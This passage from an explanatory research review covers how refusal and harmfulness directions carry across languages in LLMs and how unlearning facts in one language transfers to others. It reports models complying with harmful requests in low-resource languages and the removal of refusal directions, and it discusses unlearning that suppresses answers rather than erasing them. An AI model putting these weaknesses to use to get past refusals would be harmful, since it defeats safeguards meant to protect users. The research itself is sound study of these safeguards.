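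They then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone and scored every request by how far its activation extended along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, often even where the model seldom refused. But scores were lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. If harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2 in English, but about 4 and −2 in Yoruba, the gap is about 6 in both languages, but the model refuses harmful requests only in English. Such a shift would explain how Llama could separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba and still comply with most of the harmful ones.

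This account predicts that a stronger signal should restore refusals, and it largely did. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language as well as the high-resource data. They added the direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 60 to 80 points in Gemma, from 15 to 42 in Qwen and from 27 to 42 in Llama. A wider gap shows that the models refused more selectively, which makes it better evidence than a fall in compliance alone.

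The remaining failures differed between models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had labelled 94% as harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% as harmful, and the model answered them even with the direction added. A weak harmfulness signal therefore can't fully explain Qwen's failures.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, its harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They retried the harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered, this time adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests.

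The evidence conflicts for the languages with the least training data. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models in 18 languages. Like Aziz and colleagues, they found that in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, harm stayed easy to detect in the activations even when the models complied. But in Yoruba and Zulu, detection fell almost to chance in the later layers, whereas Aziz and colleagues found it well above chance in Yoruba.

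The choice of harmless requests may explain the difference. Aziz and colleagues extended Wang and colleagues' dataset, which takes its harmful requests from safety benchmarks and its harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. A direction could separate the two sets partly by topic or style. Ifebi and colleagues instead rewrote each harmful request into a harmless one with the same structure and similar length, so telling them apart depends more on understanding what each request asks for. Their result suggests that models often don't recognise harm in the weakest languages. If so, a stronger response to the existing signal would not be enough.

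### More than one direction

All these experiments treat refusal, or the recognition of harm, as depending mostly on one direction, which may be too simple. In every model it tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions that controlled refusals, both individually and when mixed in any positive amounts. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that languages share a direction that refusals need, but the other directions could still differ between languages.

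Ifebi and colleagues found signs of such differences. They fitted five directions, mainly to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, and measured how well each separated them in other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first direction separated them by 9.7 units in English and by an average of 5.3 in the other languages. The second averaged −0.9 outside English, so it tended to place harmless requests on the harmful side. The remaining directions also carried over poorly in all three models. But the researchers used recorded activations and did not test whether removing these directions stopped the models from refusing, so the last four may have little to do with refusals in practice.

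Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example when a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that many were only moderately similar. After they removed the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time for the kinds unrelated to safety. Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more of everything, and which one was added mainly affected the wording of the refusal. They attribute this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, with more specialised features around it. Their study did not compare languages, but a shared core would allow an English direction to disable refusals in other languages even if other parts of the mechanism differed.

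The pattern of refusals also suggests that refusal has one main component. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed which harmful requests models refused and found that a single factor dominated across types of harm and was more than seven times as large as the next. This is weaker evidence than removing a direction, because separate mechanisms would also vary together if the same safety training had strengthened them all.

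How much of the refusal mechanism languages share may depend on the model. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), refusal works much the same way across languages in models that keep safety and language identity largely separate, but not in some other architectures. Sarvam-30B may be a model in which languages share the recognition of harmful requests more than the response to them. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use best tracked whether a request was harmful. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two.

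The model may recognize harm in a way that is shared across languages but use different experts in each language to turn that recognition into refusals. The experts listed for each language overlapped in the last layer no more than chance would predict, but we would also expect this if none of the experts there tracked harm and the lists were arbitrary. Switching off the experts listed for one language and checking whether the model still refused in the others would help decide between these explanations.

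## Does unlearning a fact in one language remove it in others?

Unlearning a fact in one language usually weakens it in others without removing it completely, and the size of the effect varies widely. When researchers made two models unlearn the same kind of facts in English, one model's score on the German questions fell by 7 points and the other's by 73. Much of that gap exists because the first model could barely answer the German questions even before unlearning.

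*Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early papers on this question, both from 2024. Choi, Min and Choo argued that English text alone is not enough to unlearn facts that a model has learned in several languages. Lu and Koehn, in *Learn and Unlearn*, showed that sensitive information a model learns in one language can spread to others. Both papers recommended unlearning in several languages at once.

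### Facts about invented authors

Most later studies use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City and has won the Prix Goncourt. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 answers, then split the authors into a forget set and a retain set. In the 1% version, the model has to forget two authors, or 40 answers.

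Outsiders rarely know in which languages a model has read about a real person such as Alan Turing. Invented authors don't appear in a model's original training data, so researchers can choose the language in which it learns about them. If they use only Turkish, any answer the model gives about these authors in German must either draw on the Turkish training text or be a guess. The model can sometimes guess correctly, since a surname like Al-Kuwaiti strongly suggests where an author comes from.

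Invented facts also have drawbacks. The model learns them in a short burst of extra training, and Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) caution in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that facts from its original training may respond differently to unlearning. Translation can also change people's names. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the French version with Google Translate, which turned the surname Al-Kuwaiti into "Al-Koweïtien", so the model also had to connect two names for one man. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by leaving names untranslated in their own set of invented people.

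### Training a model to forget

Gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning methods, reverses ordinary training for the forget set and continues it for the retain set. It minimises

*L* = −α<sub>1</sub> CE(*D*<sub>forget</sub>; θ) + α<sub>2</sub> CE(*D*<sub>retain</sub>; θ)

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimize the loss, *L*. *D*<sub>forget</sub> and *D*<sub>retain</sub> are the two sets of questions and answers. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer. The numbers α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> set how much each part of the loss counts, and Farashah and colleagues set both to 1.

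If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, −log *p* rises from 0.7 to 4.6. The first term has a minus sign, so a rise in −log *p* on the forget set lowers the loss, and training makes the right answers less likely. But −log *p* has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering a probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which may damage its other abilities. Farashah and colleagues also tested a version with a third term, which penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions on other text.

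Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses a loss that levels off:

*L* = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*))<sup>β</sup>]

The average runs over the forget set, where *x* is a question and *y* the answer to be forgotten. The model being trained gives that answer the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), and a frozen reference model gives it π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*). β controls how strongly the loss responds to the ratio between them. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the trained model's is a tenth of the reference model's, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth. Since the loss can't fall below zero, making the answer even less likely soon reduces the loss very little, so training has less and less effect on it.

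A third approach trains the model to give a different answer. Xiang and colleagues did this with DPO, the method Li and colleagues had used to reduce toxic text. For each question about an author to be forgotten, the preferred reply was a phrase such as "I'm not sure", drawn from a pool of 100, and the rejected reply was the true answer. They also penalised changes in the model's predictions about authors whose facts it should retain.

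None of these objectives covers any language other than the one used for unlearning, so if unlearning a fact in English also removes it in German, that is a side effect of how the model works.

### Absolute and relative drops

Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about the authors in English, German, Turkish, Russian or Chinese, made each model unlearn two authors in the same language or another of the five, and then asked about those authors in all five. A smaller language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its meaning matched the correct one, and human checkers agreed with its judgements 89% of the time. The researchers repeated the Qwen tests with five different forget sets but ran each Gemma test only once.

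The table shows what happened when both teaching and unlearning were in English.

| Language of question | Qwen: score before | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: share lost | Gemma: score before | Gemma: points lost | Gemma: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 97% | 97 | 94 | 97% |
| German | 11 | 7 | 64% | 86 | 73 | 85% |
| Russian | 15 | 9 | 60% | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| Turkish | 10 | 4 | 40% | 31 | 29 | 94% |
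| Chinese | 14 | 4 | 29% | 12 | 4 | 33% |

The German transfer rate, as defined so far, is 8% for Qwen (7 ÷ 90) and 78% for Gemma (73 ÷ 94). The German losses are much closer when measured as a share of the starting score, at 64% and 85%. Qwen had learned the facts in English but scored only 11 in German before unlearning, so there was very little to remove. The 8% transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that Qwen stores the facts separately in English and German.

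Relative drops are unreliable when starting scores are small. Across the five forget sets, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's German loss runs from 4 to 10 points, or 36% to 91% of the starting score. The interval for Chinese includes zero. Some of the 11 or 14 points in the starting scores may also come from lucky guesses, which unlearning would not be expected to remove.

A better comparison comes from a Qwen model that learned the facts in all five languages and scored at least 92 in each. After unlearning in English, its score fell by 88 points in English, 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. Because every starting score was high, the absolute and relative drops are nearly the same. The model was trained on the facts in each language, so it could have stored them separately for each. Yet unlearning in English still removed about half of its Turkish and German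 scores, which suggests that storage for those languages was not fully separate, unless much of the loss was general damage to the model.

### Facts learned in ten languages

Farashah and colleagues describe forgetting as mostly language-specific, which seems to conflict with these results. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. They compared the length-adjusted probability it gave the right answer with the probability given by a model that had never learned about those two authors.

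Their figures can be corrected as Skow and colleagues do, by counting only the probability above the level of the model that never learned the facts. The table shows the corrected results for seven of the ten languages after unlearning in English.

| Language of question | Before unlearning | Never learned | After gradient difference | Share removed | After NPO | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
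| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 110% | 0.25 | 82% |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 84% | 0.68 | 33% |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 77% | 0.75 | 23% |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 76% | 0.68 | 30% |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 55% | 0.76 | 17% |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 35% | 0.83 | 10% |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 18% | 0.96 | 3% |

"Mostly language-specific" is a fair description of the NPO results, but not of those for gradient difference, which also removed most of the knowledge in French, Indonesian and Korean. NPO removed less knowledge in English too, but that explains only part of the difference, because its effect in French was 40% of its effect in English, compared with 76% for gradient difference. In English, gradient difference made the right answers less likely than they were in a model that had never learned them. Overshooting like this may disturb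 more of what the languages share, or it may simply do more damage.

The researchers argue that the pattern across languages is similar whichever unlearning method is used. Correlations between the patterns for their three methods ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. But a correlation doesn't measure the overall size of an effect, so the order of the languages can be identical for two methods even if one removes three times as much as the other. The correlations would also be higher if they included the ten cases in which the model was tested in the language of unlearning, because every method has a strong effect there.

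Averages can hide large differences between facts. After Aya was trained with gradient difference to unlearn facts about Al-Kuwaiti in English, it made up a "Pearl of the Persia" award when asked in English about his honours, but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. When asked in French where he was born, it wrongly answered Paris, although both facts were in the same forget set.

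A model can also keep giving the right answer after unlearning lowers that answer's probability, so how well unlearning seems to carry over depends on the measure. For *μ²-Bench*, a later benchmark from the same group as *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models about invented people in four languages, made them unlearn a few of those people in the same four, and tested them in four other languages. In one test on Gemma3-12B, the average probability of the right answer in the other languages fell from 56% to 26%, but the share of answers that a second model judged correct fell only from 77% to 73%.

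The benchmark also showed a model answering in the wrong language. Before unlearning, its most likely next word in one English answer was "wolves"; afterwards it was "lobos", the Spanish for wolves. A test that checks for the English word would count this fact as forgotten. Judging answers by meaning, as *μ²-Bench* and Xiang and colleagues do, should catch more such cases.

### Unlearning in a language the model can barely answer in

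The most surprising result in Xiang and colleagues' study comes from a Qwen model that had learned the facts only in Turkish. It scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning in English removed 10 of the 11 points in English, but it also removed 55 points in Turkish. By the usual formula, the transfer rate from English to Turkish would be 550%.

The model taught in Turkish could evidently link English questions to the facts it had learned, even though it couldn't answer in English. Xiang and colleagues tested this by asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. The Turkish-taught model's score on English questions rose by 33 points. A model taught in English gained 61 points on German questions when it could answer in English. Its score of 11 when answering in German had therefore greatly understated how much it could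 recall from German questions.

This suggests that an English question can activate a fact the model learned in Turkish, even if the model can't then express it in English. If so, unlearning with English text would weaken the fact, or the model's access to it, and the loss would show up in Turkish, where the model's score was much higher to begin with. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since the model's Turkish score on the retain set, the authors it was supposed to remember, fell by only 2 points.

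Across the 20 language pairs, the gain from answering in the taught language was only partly related to the amount of forgetting that carried over, with a correlation of 0.50. The largest gain of all came when the English-taught model was asked questions in German, yet unlearning in German removed only 17 of its 93 points in English.

Alternatively, the training may have taught the model to answer "I don't know" whenever it saw an author's name. An invented name can be spelled the same in English and Turkish, so this habit could carry over even if the model stored the facts separately for each language. The facts would still be in the model, and Xiang and colleagues find signs in its internal activations that unlearning suppresses answers more than it erases them. Repeating the test in English, with only the names in different scripts, would show how much the name contributes.

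### Script, language family and training data

Xiang and colleagues chose their languages to separate similarity in script from similarity in language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The next table shows how much Qwen's score changed in the language in which it learned the facts, after unlearning in each language. These cases are the most informative because the starting scores are all high.

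| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Turkish | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

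The researchers conclude that both script and language family matter, and that transfer is strongest between languages that share both. Their results support the effect of script more strongly than the effect of family. After unlearning in English, the model lost far more in Turkish and German than in Russian and Chinese. But it lost no more in German than in Turkish, although German is much more closely related to English. The small difference between Russian and Chinese is the main evidence in the table that family matters.

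Gemma's results follow the same order, but the barrier between scripts is much weaker. Unlearning in English lowered its score by 83 points when it had learned the facts in Turkish, 79 in German, 60 in Russian and 42 in Chinese. The order disappears with other unlearning methods. In tests whose starting scores match Gemma's exactly, NPO lowered scores by 54 to 60 points in all four languages, and gradient ascent, which only makes the answers in the forget set less likely, lowered them by 72 to 85. These figures show little sign of a script effect, although Xiang and colleagues regard the pattern as broadly consistent across methods. The effect may depend partly on training the model to say "I don't know".

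*μ²-Bench* reports no general trend for script or for the amount of training data. When Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B had learned and unlearned facts in four languages with Latin script, the probability of the right answer fell further in Spanish and Latvian than in Chinese and Urdu for all four unlearning methods, which agrees with Xiang and colleagues. But when Qwen had learned and unlearned facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, it still forgot more in English and Latvian than in Korean and Urdu, which a shared script can't explain. The greater forgetting in languages with Latin script also largely disappeared when the researchers judged answers by meaning instead of probability.

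The second of these tests provides little evidence about shared script in any case, because languages grouped as "non-Latin" may have no characters in common. Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai use four different scripts, and neither Korean nor Urdu normally uses any of them.

Farashah and colleagues used a database of language features to look for other kinds of similarity. Similarity in syntax, or how a language builds sentences, best predicted the spread of forgetting, followed by similarity in speech sounds. Japanese and Korean, for example, have similar grammar but different scripts. Unlearning in Japanese by gradient difference cut the probability of the right answer in Korean from 0.93 to 0.29, while leaving it at 0.73 in Arabic.

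Syntax is still a weak predictor. Its correlation with the spread of forgetting was between 0.35 and 0.40, so it accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. Related languages also tend to share vocabulary, names and subject matter, and the correlation may partly reflect these. Korean is an exception. After unlearning in English, forgetting was greater in Korean than in Russian, although only Russian is related to English.

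The amount of training text may also matter. Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning carries over best from languages with a lot of training text, namely English and Chinese. The table supports this for English, but unlearning in Chinese usually affected the other languages less than unlearning in German did, so English may be a special case. Many models seem to do part of their processing in a form close to English, which would give English text unusual influence over facts in other languages.

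Even the special position of English may depend on the unlearning method. With Farashah and colleagues' extended version of gradient difference, English lost more from unlearning in each of the nine other languages than that language lost from unlearning in English. With NPO, the reverse was true in most pairs, though by small margins. The researchers attribute such asymmetries to how the model represents each language, but a fixed property of a pair of languages shouldn't reverse when the method changes.

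They also describe unlearning in Farsi as having a clear effect on Arabic and the reverse effect as marginal, but their full results show a smaller difference. With the extended method, unlearning in Farsi lowered the probability of the right answer in Arabic from 0.91 to 0.28, and unlearning in Arabic lowered it in Farsi from 0.91 to 0.41.

### Hindi in two scripts

Languages that use different scripts also differ in grammar, vocabulary and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of script. Writing one language in two scripts removes much of this problem. Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added versions of Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, for a total of seven variants including English. They used a harder version of the task, with 20 authors to forget instead of two.

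Lizzo and Heck also use a stricter measure. They compare a model's outputs after unlearning with those of a reference model, using a statistical test, and count the unlearning as successful if the *p*-value exceeds 0.1. A low *p*-value means that the two sets of outputs differ more than chance would readily explain. They call the reference the original model, but the *p*-values before unlearning are close to zero, which makes sense only if the reference never learned the facts.

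This criterion tests whether a difference is detectable, but it is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten. A *p*-value of 0.2 doesn't mean twice as much forgetting as 0.1, and these values can't be converted into a transfer rate. A method can also fail by damaging the model. Gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's score for general ability to zero, and the outputs of a model that damaged don't resemble those of a working model that never learned the facts.

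After unlearning in English, Llama 3 scored 0.174 in Hindi written in Latin letters but only 0.040 in Devanagari. Aya-23 scored almost the same, at 0.149 and 0.040. Changing only the script was therefore enough to determine whether unlearning transferred. The difference was proportionally larger in the opposite direction, where Llama 3 scored 0.112 in English after unlearning in Latin-script Hindi but 0.002 after unlearning in Devanagari.

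The Llama 4 results weaken the case that script affects whether unlearning carries over. After unlearning in English, Hindi fell short of the threshold in both scripts, with 0.095 in Latin letters and 0.085 in Devanagari. For unlearning in Latin-script Hindi and testing in Devanagari, one table gives 0.285, a clear success, but two others give about 0.085, a failure. Script probably matters in some models, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

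All of these results come from UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method of removing parts of a model's weights, for which they also cite their own patent application. With unlearning in English and testing in Spanish on Llama 3, UNLEARN reached 0.197, while every other method stayed far below one in a billion. But the other methods had also missed the threshold when both unlearning and testing were in English, so their failure in Spanish is weak evidence about whether forgetting carries over. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison after carefully tuning the other methods.

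The same problem affects older models. In Llama 2, which had learned little Spanish, unlearning in English failed when tested in Spanish, but unlearning in Spanish failed just as badly. As with native edits, a failure to transfer from another language is informative only if the method works within the target language.

### Unlearning in several languages at once

Unlearning facts in more languages usually carries over more strongly to the others. In Xiang and colleagues' Qwen model that had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score by 5 to 8 points. Unlearning in all three together lowered it by 58 points, far more than the three separate losses combined. In Russian, the separate losses were 19, 21 and 11 points, and unlearning in all three languages lowered the score by 63.

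One explanation is that a model trained to unlearn a fact only in English can satisfy the training objective by changing only how it retrieves the fact in English. Training in three languages is more likely to change something the model uses for all three. But it also provides more text for unlearning, which may account for part of the gain.

Lizzo and Heck found a similar benefit when they unlearned in every available language except the one they tested. For Llama 4, the *p*-value in Spanish rose from 0.218 with the best single language to 0.423. They report an improvement for every language they held out, but Aya-23's Spanish result was 0.165, worse than the 0.248 from unlearning in English alone. *μ²-Bench* found that LingTea, a method Choi, Min and Choo had designed for several languages, had the best overall results in languages left out of the unlearning. It ranked first in 72 of 84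 comparisons.

Even after a model unlearns facts in many languages, some of them remain accessible. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then made it unlearn some of these people in all eight. They tracked individual facts because a model that answers half of the questions correctly in both English and Tamil may have forgotten the same facts in both languages or a different half in each. Their persistence score is the share of facts the model can no longer recall in one language but can still recall in another.

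After NPO, the average persistence score between the eight languages was 15% with two people to forget, 37% with six and 31% with ten. For facts forgotten in English, the scores were lower, at 7%, 17% and 17%. For facts forgotten in Tamil, they were higher, at 17%, 44% and 40%. A privacy check in Tamil would therefore have missed many facts that a user could still retrieve in another language, and a check in English would have missed fewer.

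Persistence was lower in Spanish and Afrikaans, with averages between 10% and 15%. The researchers used neither language for teaching or unlearning. The score doesn't account for how many of the facts the model could recall in these languages before unlearning, and a fact it could never recall in Spanish can't persist there. The lower averages therefore don't show that unlearning works better in such languages.

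### Stereotypes

Farashah and colleagues also tried to make Aya unlearn stereotypes, and the effect spread much more evenly across languages. They turned SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about people from different countries, into multiple-choice questions. One question describes a person as wealthy and asks where they come from. The options are South Korean (the stereotyped answer), three other places or nationalities, and "Unknown". The training penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown".

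After this training in English, Aya chose stereotyped answers much less often in every language tested. NPO gave similar results. Unlearning facts about invented authors had carried over far less evenly in the same model, so how well unlearning carries over seems to depend on what is unlearned. Choosing "Unknown" is closer to refusing a request than to forgetting a birthplace, because the model can apply one rule to every question. The two experiments are also difficult to compare directly, because the stereotypes come from the model's original training and differed in strength between languages before unlearning.

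Unlearning had a strong effect in Japanese whichever language the researchers used for it. They suggest that Japanese representations may be close to those that other languages share. But the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text after the training, so some of the effect may reflect a wider disruption of the model. To stop the model from answering "Unknown" to everything, the researchers penalised changes in its predictions on a separate set of general questions. But SeeGULL has no comparable questions with a different correct answer, so a general preference for "Unknown" would look the same as successful removal of stereotypes.

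## How much of the forgetting in other languages is general damage?

After unlearning a fact in English, a model may fail a German question about it because it has become worse at German questions in general. The failure is only evidence that the forgetting carried over if the model still correctly answers comparable German questions from the retain set.

### Matched facts to forget and keep

A good control is a fact that general damage would remove as easily as the targeted one. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* presents CLLPU, a benchmark built around such controls. It pairs each topic to forget with a similar topic to keep, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, both major Atlantic hurricanes of 2024. It then pairs facts of the same kind across the two topics.

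The result is 800 pairs of facts. Each fact has one main question and three rewordings in each of ten languages, which makes 64,000 questions. Another 8,000 questions cover facts left out of the model's training.

The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the facts in all ten languages. The model is unlikely to have known them already, because the events took place after its release in July 2024. The researchers then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time and tested the results in all ten. For 500 pairs, the goal was for the model to forget the targeted fact in every language. The standard for success was a reference model trained only on the facts to keep. For the other 300 pairs, the goal was for the model to forget the fact in one language only.

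The damage was much clearer on the matched facts, which the model was meant to keep, than on a broader test. When the goal was to forget in one language, gradient ascent lowered average accuracy on a ten-language reading test only from 80.9% to 78.7%, but it lowered the score on the matched facts, in the language used for unlearning, from 0.83 to 0.08.

Close matching can also make the forgetting of similar facts look like general damage. A model that loses facts about Milton after unlearning facts about Helene may have forgotten only similar storms. Testing a third set of unrelated facts would help distinguish the two.

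### Correcting the transfer rate for damage

The benchmark's scores come mainly from ROUGE-L, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the correct answer. The table shows average scores for NPO when the goal was to forget the facts in every language.

| Facts | Language of question | Before | After NPO | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | Source language | 0.766 | 0.081 | 0.685 |
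| To forget | Other languages | 0.766 | 0.111 | 0.655 |
| To keep | Source language | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.024 |
| To keep | Other languages | 0.763 | 0.391 | 0.372 |

The paper doesn't report transfer rates, so the rates below are this reference's own calculations from its averages. The raw transfer rate for NPO is

0.655 ÷ 0.685 = 96%

Subtracting the drops for the facts to keep gives the selective transfer rate:

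(0.655 − 0.372) ÷ (0.685 − 0.024) = 43%

By this calculation, general damage could account for 57% of the forgetting in other languages. Three variants of NPO give similar selective rates, between 40% and 43%. Gradient difference gives 46%, but this rate is based on small selective drops of 0.16 in the source language and 0.07 in other languages. Gradient ascent has no meaningful selective rate because it erased the facts the model was supposed to keep almost as thoroughly as those it was supposed to forget.

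Subtraction probably understates selective transfer, because unlearning can't selectively remove facts that general damage has already removed. In other languages, the score on the facts to keep fell to 51% of its original value after NPO. Damage on that scale alone would have left a score of about 0.39 on the facts to forget, and the actual score was 72% below that. The same calculation gives 89% in the source language, so the selective transfer rate would be about 80% (72 ÷ 89). The 43% from subtraction is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

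Every method except gradient ascent also trained the model on the facts it was meant to keep, in the source language but not in the other nine. SimNPO, an NPO variant, raised the score on these facts in the source language from 0.763 to 0.779. This training may therefore explain part of the difference between languages. Training on the facts to keep in all ten languages, while unlearning the other facts in only one, would show how large that part is.

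Scores for the forgotten facts can also fall further than losing those facts would explain. The reference model, which never learned them, scored 0.208, probably because wrong answers share some words with right ones. NPO pushed scores below that level in both the source language and other languages. If we count only the fall to 0.208 as lost knowledge, the raw transfer rate is 100%, and the rest of the drop reflects something else, such as garbled answers.

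A privacy test showed the same overshoot. It measured how often a fact from the forget set scored as more familiar to a model than a fact left out of its training, so 50% is chance. The figure was 97% before unlearning, 46% for the reference model and 20% after NPO. After NPO, the forgotten facts usually scored as less familiar than facts the model was never trained on, which could reveal that someone had removed them.

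In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues compare individual facts instead of subtracting averages. They give each fact a forgetting score of 1 minus the average probability of the right answer across languages. One version of their measure is the chance that a random fact from the forget set has a higher score than a random fact from the retain set. They compare this chance with the result for a model that never learned the forget set. Damage that affects both sets equally leaves the chance near 50%, however far the probabilities of the right answers fall.

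On this measure, LingTea, the method designed for several languages, did best in 11 of 12 tests in languages left out of the unlearning. But because the score averages across languages first, a model can score well while failing to separate the two sets in one language. The score also ranks facts without measuring how much the model has forgotten, so a small but consistent difference between the sets can produce a perfect score.

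### Differences between source languages

The amount of damage varies greatly with the language of unlearning. In one test in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, after unlearning in Arabic with NPO, the model scored 0.596 on the facts it was supposed to keep when the questions were in Arabic, but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. Almost any forgetting in those languages could therefore be general damage.

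Transfer between two languages can also be very unequal. After unlearning in Bengali by gradient difference, the model still scored 0.519 on the targeted facts in English, but after unlearning in English, it scored only 0.009 on them in Bengali. This might mean that the model answers Bengali questions using knowledge stored mainly through English, but relies much less on Bengali to answer English questions. However, the Bengali score is so low that general damage is also a plausible explanation. In languages other than the one used for unlearning, gradient difference lowered the average score on facts the model was meant to keep from 0.763 to 0.214. The researchers also chose the training settings separately for each source language, so the English run may have been harsher.

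Unlearning in English appears much more selective when a language model judges whether the answers are correct. When the goal was to forget the targeted facts in every language, unlearning in English with NPO lowered their score from 0.82 to 0.04 in English and from 0.77 to 0.04 in the other languages. Scores for the facts to keep fell from 0.83 to 0.77 in English and from 0.77 to 0.60 in the other languages. Subtracting the drops for the facts to keep gives a selective transfer rate of 76%.

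The clearest case of forgetting that general damage can't explain comes from BalDRO-NPO, a variant that concentrates on the facts the model has forgotten least. When it was used to make the model forget in English only, the average score for the targeted facts in the other nine languages fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while the score for the facts to keep stayed at 0.79. The English-only result is probably based on just a few dozen facts, since the 300 targeted facts are spread over ten languages.

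NPO in English lowered the judge's average score for the facts to keep in other languages only from 0.79 to 0.74. With ROUGE-L, the drop was much larger, from 0.77 to 0.29 on average across nine topics assigned to English, Chinese or Japanese. The results varied too little between topics for the English ones to have kept most of their original ROUGE-L score.

One possible explanation is that the model gave correct answers in the wrong language. It had rehearsed these facts in English, so it may have answered a Japanese question with an English place name. ROUGE-L would give such an answer little or no credit, but a judge might accept it. Hwang and colleagues saw similar language mixing after unlearning. Xiang and colleagues found that a ROUGE-L measure agreed with human raters on 62% to 68% of answers, while a GPT-5 judge agreed with them on 94% to 96%.

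Some of the damage is real, however. When the goal was to forget in every language, NPO lowered average accuracy on the reading test from 81% to 57%. That test is multiple-choice, so answering in the wrong language can't explain the fall. The judge may be stricter in some languages than in others, which is why the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Using the judge on all ten source languages, with human checks in each, would show how much of the apparent damage comes from ROUGE-L.

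### Forgetting in one language only

If a model stored each fact separately for each language, it should be possible to remove a fact in French and keep it in the other languages. None of the six methods in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* did this. In the languages where the targeted facts were meant to be kept, the average score for those facts fell from 0.807 before unlearning to between 0.097 and 0.179 afterwards, depending on the method.

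This is evidence against fully separate storage, but it is weaker than it appears from the raw scores, because NPO also lowered the score in those languages for facts it was supposed to keep, from 0.802 to 0.327. Its raw transfer rate was 90%, but its selective rate, calculated by subtraction, was 33%.

The training also did nothing to preserve the targeted facts in other languages, because it used only text in the source language. A model can meet that training goal by forgetting a fact in every language, even if it could have changed the answer in one language alone. Lizzo and Heck removed a part of the weights specific to one language and found that the loss stayed largely in that language. A fairer test of whether forgetting can be confined to one language would train the model to forget a fact in French while also training it to retain the same fact in the other nine languages. If it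 still forgot the fact in all of them, that would be much stronger evidence of shared storage.

### Why some studies find mostly local forgetting

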